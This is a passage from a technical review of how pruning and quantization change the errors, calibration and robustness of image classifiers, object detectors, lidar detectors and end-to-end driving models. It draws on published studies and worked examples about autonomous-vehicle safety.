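| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
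| Younger people | 2.6% | 2.7% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Older people | 3.2% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 33.1% |
| Older men | 1.1% | 2.3% | 66.9% | 71.5% |

Hooker and colleagues stress that the false positive rate rose by half for men and doubled for older men after pruning, but rose by only 6% for women. They link this to the training data, in which blond women made up 14% of the images and blond men 0.85%, and conclude that pruning preserves average performance by sacrificing performance on rare combinations of attributes.

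The rate of missed blonds fits that account less well. It rose more for women than for men, by 7.7 points compared with 5.3, although blond women were more common than blond men. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes, so an audit that compared only total errors would have found no difference between men and women. The equivalent precaution for a vehicle is to report missed pedestrians and false alarms separately in every slice of the data.

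The study also counted images whose majority label changed, and found 5,057 at 95% pruning. That count cannot be for the test set of about 20,000 images. There are only two possible labels, so each change means that most networks in one of the populations are wrong about that image, and the published error rates allow at most about 4,750 such images. The subgroup error rates do not depend on this count.

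A second measure from the same work ranks images by how much the votes differ between the unpruned and pruned networks, even if the majority choice is the same. If 25 of 30 unpruned networks choose "blond" but only 18 of 30 pruned ones do, the distance is 7 for "blond" plus 7 for "not blond", or 14. Experts can then inspect the highest-ranked images. The ranking needs no subgroup labels, which are expensive and often missing. Rare attributes were more common among the highest-ranked images than in the data as a whole.

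### One network and its compressed version

In *Beyond Test Accuracy*, Schwaiger, Schwienbacher and Roscher (2022) worked under conditions closer to those an engineer faces. They compressed three classifiers, LeNet-5 (62,000 weights), SqueezeNet (750,000) and ResNet-18 (11 million), using CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign dataset. The four methods were pruning up to 72.5% of the weights, quantizing to 8 bits, quantizing weights to 4 bits and activations to 8, and combining pruning with 8-bit quantization. The 4-bit version failed badly about half the time, and they excluded those cases.

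In the remaining cases, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but pruning changed up to 7.5% of predictions and shifted accuracy on individual classes by up to 15 points. On CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, a 15-point shift would be 150 images, more than the net loss across all 10,000. Pruning changed SqueezeNet the most and ResNet-18 the least.

One study found no pattern in which classes pruning harmed. This is compatible with the hundreds of affected classes in ResNet-50. A population of 30 networks reveals the effects that pruning has consistently, and even that method found at most two affected classes out of ten on CIFAR-10. The other effects vary from network to network, so an engineer can't rely on an earlier study to identify the vulnerable classes and has to test the network that will go into the vehicle.

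The team also compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image influences the output. After compression, the maps differed by about 7.5% on average, with no consistent direction. The networks may have begun to rely on different parts of the image, but the researchers noted that the result also raises doubts about how informative such maps are. Schwaiger and colleagues concluded that compression can significantly alter a classifier's failure modes, and that developers should consider it from early in development.

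One of the three, Schwienbacher, had reached similar conclusions about classes and saliency maps in an earlier master's thesis, *The Effects of Model Compression on the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Because of the shared author, the thesis hardly counts as independent confirmation. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned the common habit of pruning further as long as test accuracy holds.

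### Confidence after compression

A vehicle's software can use a network's confidence to discard weak detections and to slow down when perception is uncertain. Confidence calibration describes how closely that confidence matches the network's accuracy. If a well-calibrated network is 90% confident on each of 1,000 images, it should be right on about 900 of them.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the images into bins by confidence and calculates

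ECE = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a network's average confidence is 95% on half the images, of which it gets 90% right, and 70% on the other half, of which it gets 68% right. The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 percentage points.

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein measured expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 for six combinations of network and pruning method in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024). They removed individual weights, filters or channels in steps of 10%, up to 70%, and then fine-tuned each network for 40 passes through the training data.

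Removing single weights lowered the ECE at every pruning level. Removing filters or channels kept it similar or lower up to 40 or 50%, and did not raise it much beyond that. The filter percentages apply only to the layers the team chose to prune, so less of the network was removed than they suggest. In the 110-layer ResNet, the team removed filters only from the first layer of each block in the first of three stages.

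This result is compatible with Schwaiger and colleagues' finding that confidence sometimes changed drastically, especially on images whose predicted class changed, because ECE, like accuracy, is an average and can hide such changes.

Quantization has more mixed effects. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested 16 quantization methods on ten CLIP-type networks, which classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. Of 20,160 evaluations with 8-bit weights and activations, nearly 40% showed better confidence calibration (a lower ECE) than the original network, and 8.5% showed both a lower ECE and higher accuracy.

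Training made much of the difference. Quantizing after training generally disrupted the scale that turns the network's internal scores into confidences, and quantizing the text part as well nearly doubled the ECE. Quantization-aware training lowered the ECE by 5% on average. Networks originally trained on carefully selected data also did better than those trained on noisy web data.

The team easily repaired part of the damage by adjusting a single number, the scale, on a small separate dataset. The quantized networks' average ECE fell to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original networks. The originals kept their old scale, so the comparison shows the value of the adjustment more than any benefit of quantization. The adjustment cannot change which class a classifier ranks first, but in a detector it would change which boxes pass a fixed threshold, so engineers would have to set the threshold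 again.

### Corrupted images

Rain, sensor noise and poor light are routine in driving, and a classifier's accuracy on clean photographs says little about them. Researchers commonly test with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which contain the original test images after software has added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions at five levels of severity. The 2019 experiments of Hooker and colleagues gave these accuracies for ResNet-50:

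| Test images | Unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% |
| Impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% |

At 90% pruning, the network lost 4 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and 17 under impulse noise. At 70%, the losses under fog and changed brightness were barely larger than on clean images. The same work reports a 60% relative fall in accuracy on a set of unusually difficult photographs, but the unpruned network classified 0.89% of those correctly, so the fall amounts to about 40 images out of 7,500.

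Mitra and colleagues found no such harm on CIFAR-10-C. After pruning, accuracy on corrupted images stayed the same or improved in all but one case, a 164-layer ResNet that began to lose accuracy once pruning had removed about 60% of its channels. Corruption did far more damage than pruning. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from above 90% to below 55%, with or without pruning, and ECE could rise more than fivefold.

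Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) also report encouraging results in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*. They tested 15 compression variants on each of three networks, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and the compact MobileNetV2. To calculate the mean corruption error (mCE), they divided the compressed network's error rate on corrupted images by the baseline's, averaged this ratio over 15 types of corruption and multiplied by 100. A score below 100 means fewer errors than the baseline. On each of two datasets, 31 of the 45 compressed networks scored 100 or less.

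Averages over the three networks suggest a reason:

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 mCE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.2% | 100 | 69.1% | 100 |
| 8-bit quantization after training | 84.2% | 105.5 | 64.4% | 109.0 |
| 50% pruning with retraining | 88.2% | 88.0 | 70.1% | 98.0 |
| The same, then 8-bit quantization | 87.3% | 94.0 | 66.5% | 105.4 |
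| Quantization-aware training, before conversion to integers | 88.3% | 88.1 | 72.7% | 94.6 |
| The same, after conversion | 73.5% | 141.8 | 58.5% | 117.2 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of the dataset with 100 classes. In these rows, the networks that did better than the baseline on corrupted images also did better on clean ones, and those that did worse on corrupted images had usually lost clean accuracy or gained little. The pruned networks had received further training, which could help because the baselines were not especially accurate for this dataset. The networks that Mitra and colleagues pruned also had extra training, in their case 40 more passes through the data. In the ImageNet experiment, where pruned and unpruned networks had equal training, pruning did harm.

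Extra training may therefore explain much of the improvement. To separate its effect from that of pruning, engineers would have to give the unpruned network the same additional training and compare the two networks. The distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to release a particular network, since the vehicle benefits either way, but it does matter to anyone who expects pruning alone to make a network more robust.

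### Four-bit networks

The most recent results come from stronger compression. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored the weights of image classifiers in 4 bits without retraining and left the activations in floating point. This shrank DeiT-Small, a transformer-based classifier, from 84 to 26 megabytes and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 79.85% to 78.94%.

Quantization reduced accuracy more under the most severe corruptions, from 39.5% to 33.8% on images with altered contrast and by about 4 points under three kinds of noise. The University of Maryland team also tested the effect of a change in visual style. They trained a version of the network on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested it on sketches. Quantization lowered accuracy by 4 points on the sketches but did not lower it on new images in the familiar styles.

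The team selected these worst cases to show the problem, so the losses are not typical. ResNet-50 lost almost nothing, but it shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so most of that network was probably never quantized.

With 3 bits, DeiT-Small still classified 73.6% of clean images correctly, 6 percentage points fewer than the original. Its average accuracy over the four corruptions fell from 34% to 12%. With 2 bits, clean accuracy fell to 4.6%. Clean accuracy can thus look tolerable at a level of compression where the model has already lost most of its accuracy on difficult images. The shrinking decision margins that Cha and colleagues measured on corrupted images are a likely explanation.

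To recover accuracy lost to quantization, Recti-Q keeps the quantized network unchanged and uses clean images to train a small correction to its final layer. For DeiT-Small, this recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost under contrast changes, but at most 0.4 points under noise. For ResNet-50, it raised accuracy under impulse noise from 19.7% to 27.0%, well above the original network's 19.8%. Quantization had lowered accuracy there by only about 0.1 points, so nearly all of the gain must come from the extra training.

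Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantization often made CLIP-type networks more robust to added noise but less accurate on natural variations, such as sketches and newly collected photographs. Quantized networks also relied more on misleading clues in the background. The team's explanation is that rounding obscures the finest details in a network's internal representation, which helps when those details are noise but hurts when they distinguish one object from another.

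Networks with less spare capacity seem to lose more accuracy under quantization. In the same experiments, the networks that lost the most accuracy under quantization also lost the most when the researchers deleted random weights, with a correlation of 0.91. Spare capacity depended on the quality of the training data as well as on network size, so engineers can't judge it from the number of weights alone. They also can't predict the loss from a network's accuracy before compression. Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, deliberately trained networks that performed normally at full precision but lost 10 to 65% in accuracy once quantized.

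Among the CLIP-type networks whose accuracy improved after quantization-aware training, those that improved most tended to have internal representations furthest from the baseline's. Higher accuracy therefore does not mean that a network has stayed close to its baseline, and a safety argument that rests on this similarity would be weakest for the networks that improved most.

### From classifiers to detectors

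A classifier assigns each picture one class from a fixed list. This is realistic for part of a vehicle's work, because traffic-sign recognition often means classifying a small image that another network has cut out. An object detector also has to determine whether anything is there and place a box around it, so it can make placement errors that a classifier cannot. A uniform drop in confidence can also make a detector miss objects while leaving a classifier's first choice unchanged.

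In the classification datasets, the object usually fills much of the picture, whereas a distant pedestrian covers a tiny part of a driving image. The evidence for that pedestrian may be a few weak activations, which rounding could plausibly affect more than the strong activations from a nearby car. None of the classifier experiments tested this.

Classifier results could also overstate how often a detector's answers change. Well over half of the PIEs showed several objects, and much of their instability may have come from the classifier having to name just one, whereas a detector can report both the canoe and the paddle.

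Many detectors use a classifier such as ResNet-50 as their first stage, so any distortion in it reaches the layers that place and score the bounding boxes. Those layers may reduce or amplify it, and fine-tuning the whole detector can also change the outcome. Mitra and colleagues left object detection and segmentation to future work. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tested only classifiers, although their leading example is a misread stop sign.

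## Experiments on object detectors and road scenes

An object detector can fail in four ways, and a classifier shares only the last of them:

- It can miss an object, either because it produces no box or because the box's confidence is below the threshold.
- It can report an object that does not exist.
- It can put a box in the wrong place or make it the wrong size.
- It can put a box in the right place but give it the wrong class.

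### Shifted boxes and lost confidence

Many benchmarks score a predicted box by its overlap with the labelled one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that shifts too far counts as both a missed object and a false detection. The same shift reduces the overlap more for small objects. If the box for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide moves 7 pixels sideways, the overlap is 13/27, or 48%, and the detection fails a 50% requirement. For a car 100 pixels wide, the same shift leaves an overlap of 87%.

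When a small drop in confidence turns detections into misses, changing the threshold may or may not recover them. In an invented example, an image shows five pedestrians, the detector also produces one false box, and the vehicle's software discards any box with confidence below 0.50.

| | Baseline network | Compressed network A | Compressed network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
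| Pedestrian 2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian 3 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Pedestrian 4 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Pedestrian 5 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| False box | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Pedestrians found | 5 | 3 | 3 |

In network A, every score has fallen by 0.04, and the vehicle no longer detects two pedestrians. Average precision stays perfect because all five pedestrians still rank above the false box. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would recover both pedestrians without accepting the false box. In network B, only the two weakest scores have fallen. Average precision drops to about 0.93, and any threshold low enough to recover both pedestrians would also accept the false box. Resetting the threshold after compression therefore only corrects a drop that affects all scores alike.

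The four-cell table used earlier to calculate churn leaves out false objects. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) includes them. It studies vehicles that run several detectors at once, and for each image it lists every labelled object plus every false object that any detector reported. Engineers could do the same with a baseline network and its compressed version. Suppose an image contains four pedestrians. Both networks find two of them, only the baseline finds the third, neither finds the fourth, and the compressed network reports one false pedestrian. Churn is the share of listed items on which exactly one network is wrong, which here is two out of five, or 40%. Nagao and Machida give every image equal weight, so a pedestrian in a crowd counts for less than one alone on a road.

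### Pruning a road-scene detector

*Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Cygert and Czyżewski, 2021) is an early study of pruned detectors for driving. They used Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. Their images came from Cityscapes (5,000 images, mostly from German cities), EuroCity Persons (47,300 images from 31 European cities) and Berkeley Deep Drive. They gradually removed the smallest weights or filters during training, up to 95% of the weights or 70% of the filters, and averaged results over five training runs.

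On Cityscapes, removing 30% of the detector's filters left mAP at 35.2 on clean images but lowered it on distorted images. Removing 70% lowered mAP by 6% on clean images and by 42%, from 15.2 to 8.8, on images with artificial snow, fog or altered lighting. Even the unpruned detector scored zero on images with added noise.

Adding random noise, blur and colour changes to the training images helped considerably. The unpruned detector's score under weather distortions rose to 25.8, and removing 70% of the filters then lowered that score by 14%, close to the 12% loss on clean images. But pruning still cut the score under noise by almost half, from 19.4 to 10.3, even though the networks had now been trained on noisy images.

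Cygert and Czyżewski also trained detectors on daytime images from EuroCity Persons and tested them on day and night images. Removing 70% of the filters lowered the score by 3.7 points by day and 5.2 at night. With the altered training images, the drop was 3.8 points in both cases. The pruned detector then scored 38.1 at night, close to the 39.2 of an unpruned detector trained on unaltered images, so altering the images made up for most of the night-time loss from pruning.

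The average again concealed large differences between classes. These are the average precision scores for detectors that had the altered training images:

| Class | Cityscapes, unpruned | Cityscapes, 70% of filters removed | Berkeley, unpruned | Berkeley, 70% of filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 57.7 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 38.8 |
| Person | 39.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 26.6 |
| Rider | 40.4 | 39.4 | 25.6 | 19.3 |
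| Bicycle | 32.9 | 31.4 | 22.1 | 16.3 |
| Motorcycle | 25.6 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 15.0 |
| Truck | 26.5 | 21.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Bus | 49.5 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 33.9 |
| Train | 22.2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All classes | 36.7 | 32.4 | 27.9 | 22.8 |

Cars, the most common class, lost little on either dataset. Riders lost only 2% of their score on Cityscapes but 25% on the Berkeley images, where motorcycles lost 31%. A team that had tested only on Cityscapes would have concluded that pruning lowers the scores for trains and trucks but hardly affects those for people on two wheels.

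Giving rare classes more weight during training recovered some of the accuracy lost to pruning. On Cityscapes, it raised the pruned detector's mAP from 32.4 to 34.3 and its score for trains from 10.0 to 18.4, while the unpruned detector gained only 0.7 points overall. On the Berkeley images, the pruned detector's score for riders rose from 19.3 to 22.2, still below the original 25.6.

There is less evidence on difficult individual cases. Cygert and Czyżewski show a partly hidden motorcycle that the pruned detector missed, and they observe more false detections under noise, but they give no counts and don't report recall at a fixed threshold. Their results differ from those of Mitra and colleagues, whose pruned classifiers stayed robust to corruption. Those classifiers had received extra training, whereas Cygert and Czyżewski pruned within the normal training schedule.

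### Quantized YOLO detectors

Cygert and Czyżewski left quantization to future work. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested it on all five sizes of YOLO12, from a family of fast detectors that process the whole image in one pass. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and measured speed on a desktop graphics card. They compared four number formats:

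- 32-bit floating point (FP32).
- 16-bit floating point (FP16).
- Dynamic 8-bit quantization, which sets activation ranges anew for each image.
- Static INT8, which freezes the ranges after a run on 1,000 calibration images.

| Network size | mAP, FP32 | mAP, static INT8 | Time per image, FP32 | FP16 | Static INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.47 | 33.25 | 3.8 ms | 2.2 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Small | 47.63 | 41.14 | 8.6 ms | 3.5 ms | 4.0 ms |
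| Medium | 52.26 | 48.53 | 20.5 ms | 6.3 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Large | 53.47 | 50.79 | 30.3 ms | 10.2 ms | 11.5 ms |
| Extra-large | 55.14 | 52.02 | 61.3 ms | 18.2 ms | 18.4 ms |

Karimov and colleagues summarise the effect of static INT8 as a loss of 3 to 7% in mAP and a speed-up of 1.5 to 3.3 times. The loss is in percentage points, so the nano network, which started at 40.47, lost 18% of its score. In their measurements, FP16 was faster than static INT8 at every network size and lost at most 0.04 points, so neither speed nor accuracy was a reason to choose INT8 on that graphics card, although they describe static INT8 as the fastest format.

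Dynamic quantization matched FP32 to four decimal places at every size but ran more slowly. Rounding to 8 bits would normally change at least the last digit, so the conversion may have left most of each network in floating point.

Most of the nano network's loss under INT8 must have come from missed objects, false objects, wrong classes or badly misplaced boxes. The mAP in the table averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, so even slightly misplaced boxes lower it. If INT8 had mainly shifted boxes a little, a score that required only 50% overlap would have barely changed, but that score fell by 9.0 points, from 56.86 to 47.87.

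The team then degraded the test images with noise, blur, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression. Low contrast and JPEG compression typically reduced mAP by less than 2% at any precision, and medium blur reduced it by 11 to 15%. Noise caused the largest losses, and static INT8 networks lost a larger share of their mAP than FP32 networks at every size. Under medium noise, the medium-sized network lost 36.1% in INT8 and 31.6% in FP32. The nano network lost nearly equal shares, 60.6% in INT8 and 59.3% in FP32, but the INT8 version had started lower and ended at an mAP of about 13.1, compared with 16.5 for FP32.

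### Adding degraded calibration images

Karimov and colleagues tried to make the INT8 networks more robust by replacing half of the calibration images with degraded ones. This made almost no difference for most network sizes and degradations. The medium-sized network's mAP on clean images was 48.53 with either calibration set, so the degraded images probably barely changed its number ranges. Under light noise, the large network lost 12.9% of its mAP instead of 18.4%, but the medium-sized one lost 22.0% instead of 17.2%.

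The team reports one notable success, the extra-large network, whose relative losses shrank under both levels of noise and on a mixed set of degradations. However, its clean mAP had also fallen, from 52.02 to 50.32, and a relative loss looks smaller when the starting score is lower. Converting the percentages back into scores gives these results:

| Test images, extra-large network | mAP, clean calibration images | mAP, half degraded |
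|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.0 | 50.3 |
| Light noise | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Medium noise | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| Medium blur | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Mixed degradations | 48.0 | 48.0 |

Only the result under medium noise improved, by 2.2 points, while the result on clean images fell by 1.7 points. One would expect this if clipping caused little of the damage, as Cha and colleagues found for an 8-bit classifier.

### Twenty-six crowd counters

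Testing five sizes of one detector gives little evidence about other designs. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 networks on a narrower task, estimating the number of people in an image. They ran each network in FP32, FP16 and INT8 on four datasets, applying 23 kinds of degradation at three severity levels. For each precision, they calculated the relative degradation, the percentage by which the average error on degraded images exceeds the error on clean ones.

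INT8 changed the relative degradation by a median of 1.91 percentage points from its FP32 value, compared with 0.04 for FP16. INT8 lowered it in 60 of the 104 combinations of network and dataset and raised it in 44, a split that chance could explain. The image degradations did much more harm than quantization. In FP32, defocus of distant parts of the scene nearly doubled the average error, and noise raised it by 82%.

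The typical change is small, but some changes are large. On one dataset, quantization raised a small network's average error on degraded images from 41.9 to 52.4 people per image. A test on clean images would have missed this increase, because the error there was almost unchanged, at 18.2 instead of 18.3.

As in the YOLO study, FP16 was almost harmless and INT8 was not always faster. On an embedded computer, INT8 was slower than FP16 in 17 of the 104 combinations. Networks with smaller speed gains tended to need more conversions between data layouts and number formats relative to their size.

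The two studies differ on noise. Karimov and colleagues found that INT8 made all five YOLO networks more sensitive to it, while Hasan and Peng found that quantization did not consistently raise or lower sensitivity across all degradations. The five YOLO networks share a design, so their results are not independent. Hasan and Peng also chose a clipping threshold for each network and dataset and kept sensitive operations at higher precision, whereas Karimov and colleagues used the conversion tool's default method. The tasks also differ, and a missed person and a false detection cancel out in a count but not in a detection score.

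Noise was among the degradations under which INT8 quantization changed the crowd counters' results most, with a median change of 5.9 points in either direction. Pruning also greatly worsened the performance of the Faster R-CNN detectors under noise. Any acceptance test should therefore evaluate images from dark scenes separately, since camera noise is strongest there.

### Lidar and multi-camera detectors

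Detectors that locate objects in three dimensions must process distances as well as image features, which can make plain INT8 conversion fail completely. In *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT*, Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma (2026) quantized PointPillars, a fast lidar detector that sorts the measured points into vertical columns and then treats the result as an image. The scores below are average precision on objects of moderate difficulty in the KITTI driving dataset, and the times come from a Jetson Orin, an embedded computer.

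| Version | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 78.49 | 64.89 | 50.55 | 32.9 ms |
| 16-bit | 78.49 | 64.71 | 50.53 | 18.3 ms |
| INT8 after training | 37.00 | 0.64 | 1.71 | 14.8 ms |
| INT8 with quantization-aware training | 72.32 | 56.82 | 45.58 | 14.8 ms |
| INT8 after training, first layer in 16-bit | 74.68 | 61.46 | 47.94 | 14.3 ms |
| INT8 after training, three layers in 16-bit | 77.52 | 63.78 | 50.23 | 18.4 ms |

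With plain INT8, the detector still found some cars but almost no cyclists or pedestrians, probably because lidar values cover a wide range. If a layer receives coordinates up to 70 metres and has 127 steps for them, each step is 0.55 metres, about the width of a pedestrian.

Fuengfusin and colleagues quantized one layer at a time and measured the loss in accuracy to find the sensitive layers. Keeping the three most sensitive layers in 16-bit restored nearly all the accuracy, but the network ran no faster on the Jetson than with 16 bits throughout. Keeping only the first layer in 16-bit preserved the speed but lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 3.8 points per class.

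They also found that calibrating with four frames instead of 4,096 raised mAP by 23.8 points. Their method sets each range from the largest value it observes, and more frames bring in more outliers. The benefit was similar for easy, moderate and hard objects, but those levels reflect size and visibility, so the result provides little evidence about unusual road users or weather. Four frames also cannot represent an operational design domain.

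*FQ-PETR* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in detectors that combine several cameras by adding information about viewing direction to the image features. The direction values ranged over about ±130 and the image features over about ±4. Quantizing the sum with a single scale gives a step of about 1, and the paper estimates that the image features then keep only three to five distinct values. Direct quantization lowered mAP by up to 20.8%.

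Yu and colleagues reduced the loss to less than 1% by redesigning the part that supplies the directions and changing how the network computes its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the scene contributes. Because these changes alter the baseline network, a safety case that relies on tests of the original design would need new tests.

Errors can also appear from one frame to the next. Anderson, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking*, used fixed cameras in simulated warehouses, where the system must recognise the same person or robot across frames. They too found attention layers sensitive to low precision, and got the best balance of speed and accuracy by quantizing only the layers that extract image features. One form of 8-bit floating-point fine-tuning could disrupt identity tracking.

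Their frame-rate test illustrates why such a failure may not show up in detection scores. When they cut the rate from 3 frames per second to 1, detection accuracy fell only from 43.0 to 42.4, but the average time the system kept an object's identity fell from 269 to 157 seconds. A vehicle that loses track of a pedestrian between frames also loses its estimate of the pedestrian's speed.

### Weighting a miss by its danger

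All the scores so far treat a pedestrian in the vehicle's path like one far behind it. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on three inputs:

- The object's present distance from the vehicle, d.
- The closest distance at which the two would pass if both kept their present speed and direction, r.
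- The time until that closest point, t, which is shorter when they approach each other faster.

Each input gives a partial score. For distance it is

κd = max(0, 1 − (d / dmax)²)

where dmax is the distance beyond which an object no longer matters. The scores κr and κt have the same form, and both are zero if the object is moving away. The weight combines all three:

κ = 1 − (1 − κd) × (1 − κr) × (1 − κt)

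Suppose the limits are 50 metres, 10 metres and 8 seconds. A pedestrian 15 metres ahead who will pass within 1 metre of the vehicle in 2 seconds has partial scores of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.94, and a weight of almost exactly 1. A pedestrian 45 metres behind a vehicle that is driving away has a weight of 0.19. If a detector finds only one of the two, ordinary recall is 50% whichever one it finds. Weighted recall, the weight of the objects found divided by the total weight, is 84% if it finds the first and 16% if it finds the second.

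For objects the detector finds, the full metric calculates the weight in the numerator from the detector's own estimates of their position and speed. The score can therefore also fall if the detector places an approaching car too far away.

The formula gives a high weight whenever one partial score is high, so a pedestrian 5 metres behind a departing vehicle still gets 0.99. A car 40 metres ahead, moving at the same speed as the vehicle, gets only 0.36, although it may brake at any moment. The formula also does not distinguish between a truck and a child.

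Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on cars in the nuScenes driving dataset, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a box had to lie within half a metre of the car's true position, the ranking differed from the ordinary ranking in 567 combinations. When the box could be up to 4 metres away, it differed in 1,425. Many of the detectors had nearly equal scores, so small changes could reorder them. With so many combinations available, engineers should fix the limits before they see the results, as they would fix the margin of an equivalence test.

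Other metrics focus on the box's position. A box that places a truck one metre too far away can have the same overlap as one that places it a metre too close, but only the first makes the vehicle brake late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that rewards boxes that cover the object and lie no farther away than its near side. In the team's earlier simulations, combining this score with the standard nuScenes score gave a correlation of 0.925 with collision rates, compared with 0.699 for mAP.

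None of these teams tested a compressed network, and no published study appears to apply a danger-weighted metric before and after compression. The calculation needs only positions and speeds, which nuScenes supplies. Engineers could report separate totals for the weights of newly missed and newly found objects.

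## Driving simulation and control studies

A perception error hurts someone only if it changes what the vehicle does. In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking 0.3 seconds after it first detects a pedestrian, then decelerates at 8 m/s². It covers 4.2 metres before the brakes act and 12.1 metres while braking, so it stops in about 16 metres. After compression, the detector misses each new pedestrian for the first three camera frames, or 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second, so the car travels another 4.2 metres before it stops.

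If the pedestrian comes into view 60 metres ahead, the delay is harmless because the car can still stop with almost 40 metres to spare. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 18 metres ahead, the car with the compressed network hits them at about 22 km/h, whereas with the baseline network it would have stopped just under 2 metres short. Both cases count as three missed boxes in a detection score. The danger-weighted metrics described earlier would distinguish the cases, but they don't calculate what the vehicle would do.

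Perception errors can also affect a vehicle's control when no object is missed. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out that outputs that jump between frames can destabilise control. Suppose the estimated distance to the car ahead alternates between 20.0 and 20.5 metres at ten frames a second. The average error is small, but the change between frames implies that the gap is alternately opening and closing at 5 metres per second. Tracking software can smooth out such jumps, but this slows the response when the car ahead brakes.

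### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, engineers run a driving model on recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with the path the human driver took. The model's outputs do not affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer the vehicle and so change the sensor data the model receives next. Engineers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulation, because a failure on a real road could injure someone.

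Suppose a model steers 10 centimetres too far to the right every half second. In an open-loop test, every frame shows the car where the human driver had it, so the error stays at 10 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after five seconds unless the model corrects the drift. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery from mistakes as things that open-loop tests cannot measure.

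Open-loop scores can also be too harsh, because they penalize a model for harmless differences from the human driver, such as passing a parked bus a little wider. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a commercial driver-assistance model to full driving, notes that some models approach human scores on open-loop benchmarks, but these scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability.

### Pruning a complete driving model

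The most detailed closed-loop evidence on pruning comes from Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*. They pruned Alpamayo-1.5-10B, an open driving model from NVIDIA. Its larger part, a vision-language model, uses camera images and the vehicle's recent motion to write a short explanation of what to do, such as slowing for a stopped car. A smaller part, the action expert, uses the vision-language model's internal values to turn random noise into a planned path in ten steps. Pruning such a model can therefore affect perception, reasoning and planning together.

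The team removed attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input, and channels, the intermediate values within a layer. To rank these units, they imagined a dial α on each unit's output, set to 1 in the normal model and 0 if the unit is removed. The slope of the training loss with respect to the dial gives an estimate of how much the loss would change without the unit:

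importance = average over clips of |∂loss / ∂α|

They calculated this on 100 driving clips, once with the loss for predicting the written explanation and once with the loss for predicting the path. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of the 36 layers and diverged in the later ones. Early layers mainly process the images, which both tasks need. In late layers, the units that matter for the explanation work mostly on text, while those that matter for the path still use the images and the vehicle's motion too. Even at the same words, a unit that helps predict the next word may not help the action expert steer.

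Kim and colleagues therefore scored each unit by the higher of its two ranks, one for paths and one for explanations, and removed the units with the lowest scores. For example, if 40 of a layer's 100 units had to be removed, a unit ranked 10th from the bottom for paths and 90th from the bottom for explanations would be removed under the path ranking alone but kept under the combined rule.

They tested each pruned model in three ways, without any retraining:

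- The open-loop test used 500 recorded clips. The model proposed six paths for the next 6.4 seconds, and the error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six.
- The closed-loop test used 250 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The team chose 150 scenes at random and 100 for high speed and sharp turning, and ran each scene twice. A run scores between 0 and 1 for progress along the route, but 0 if the vehicle leaves the road or causes a collision.
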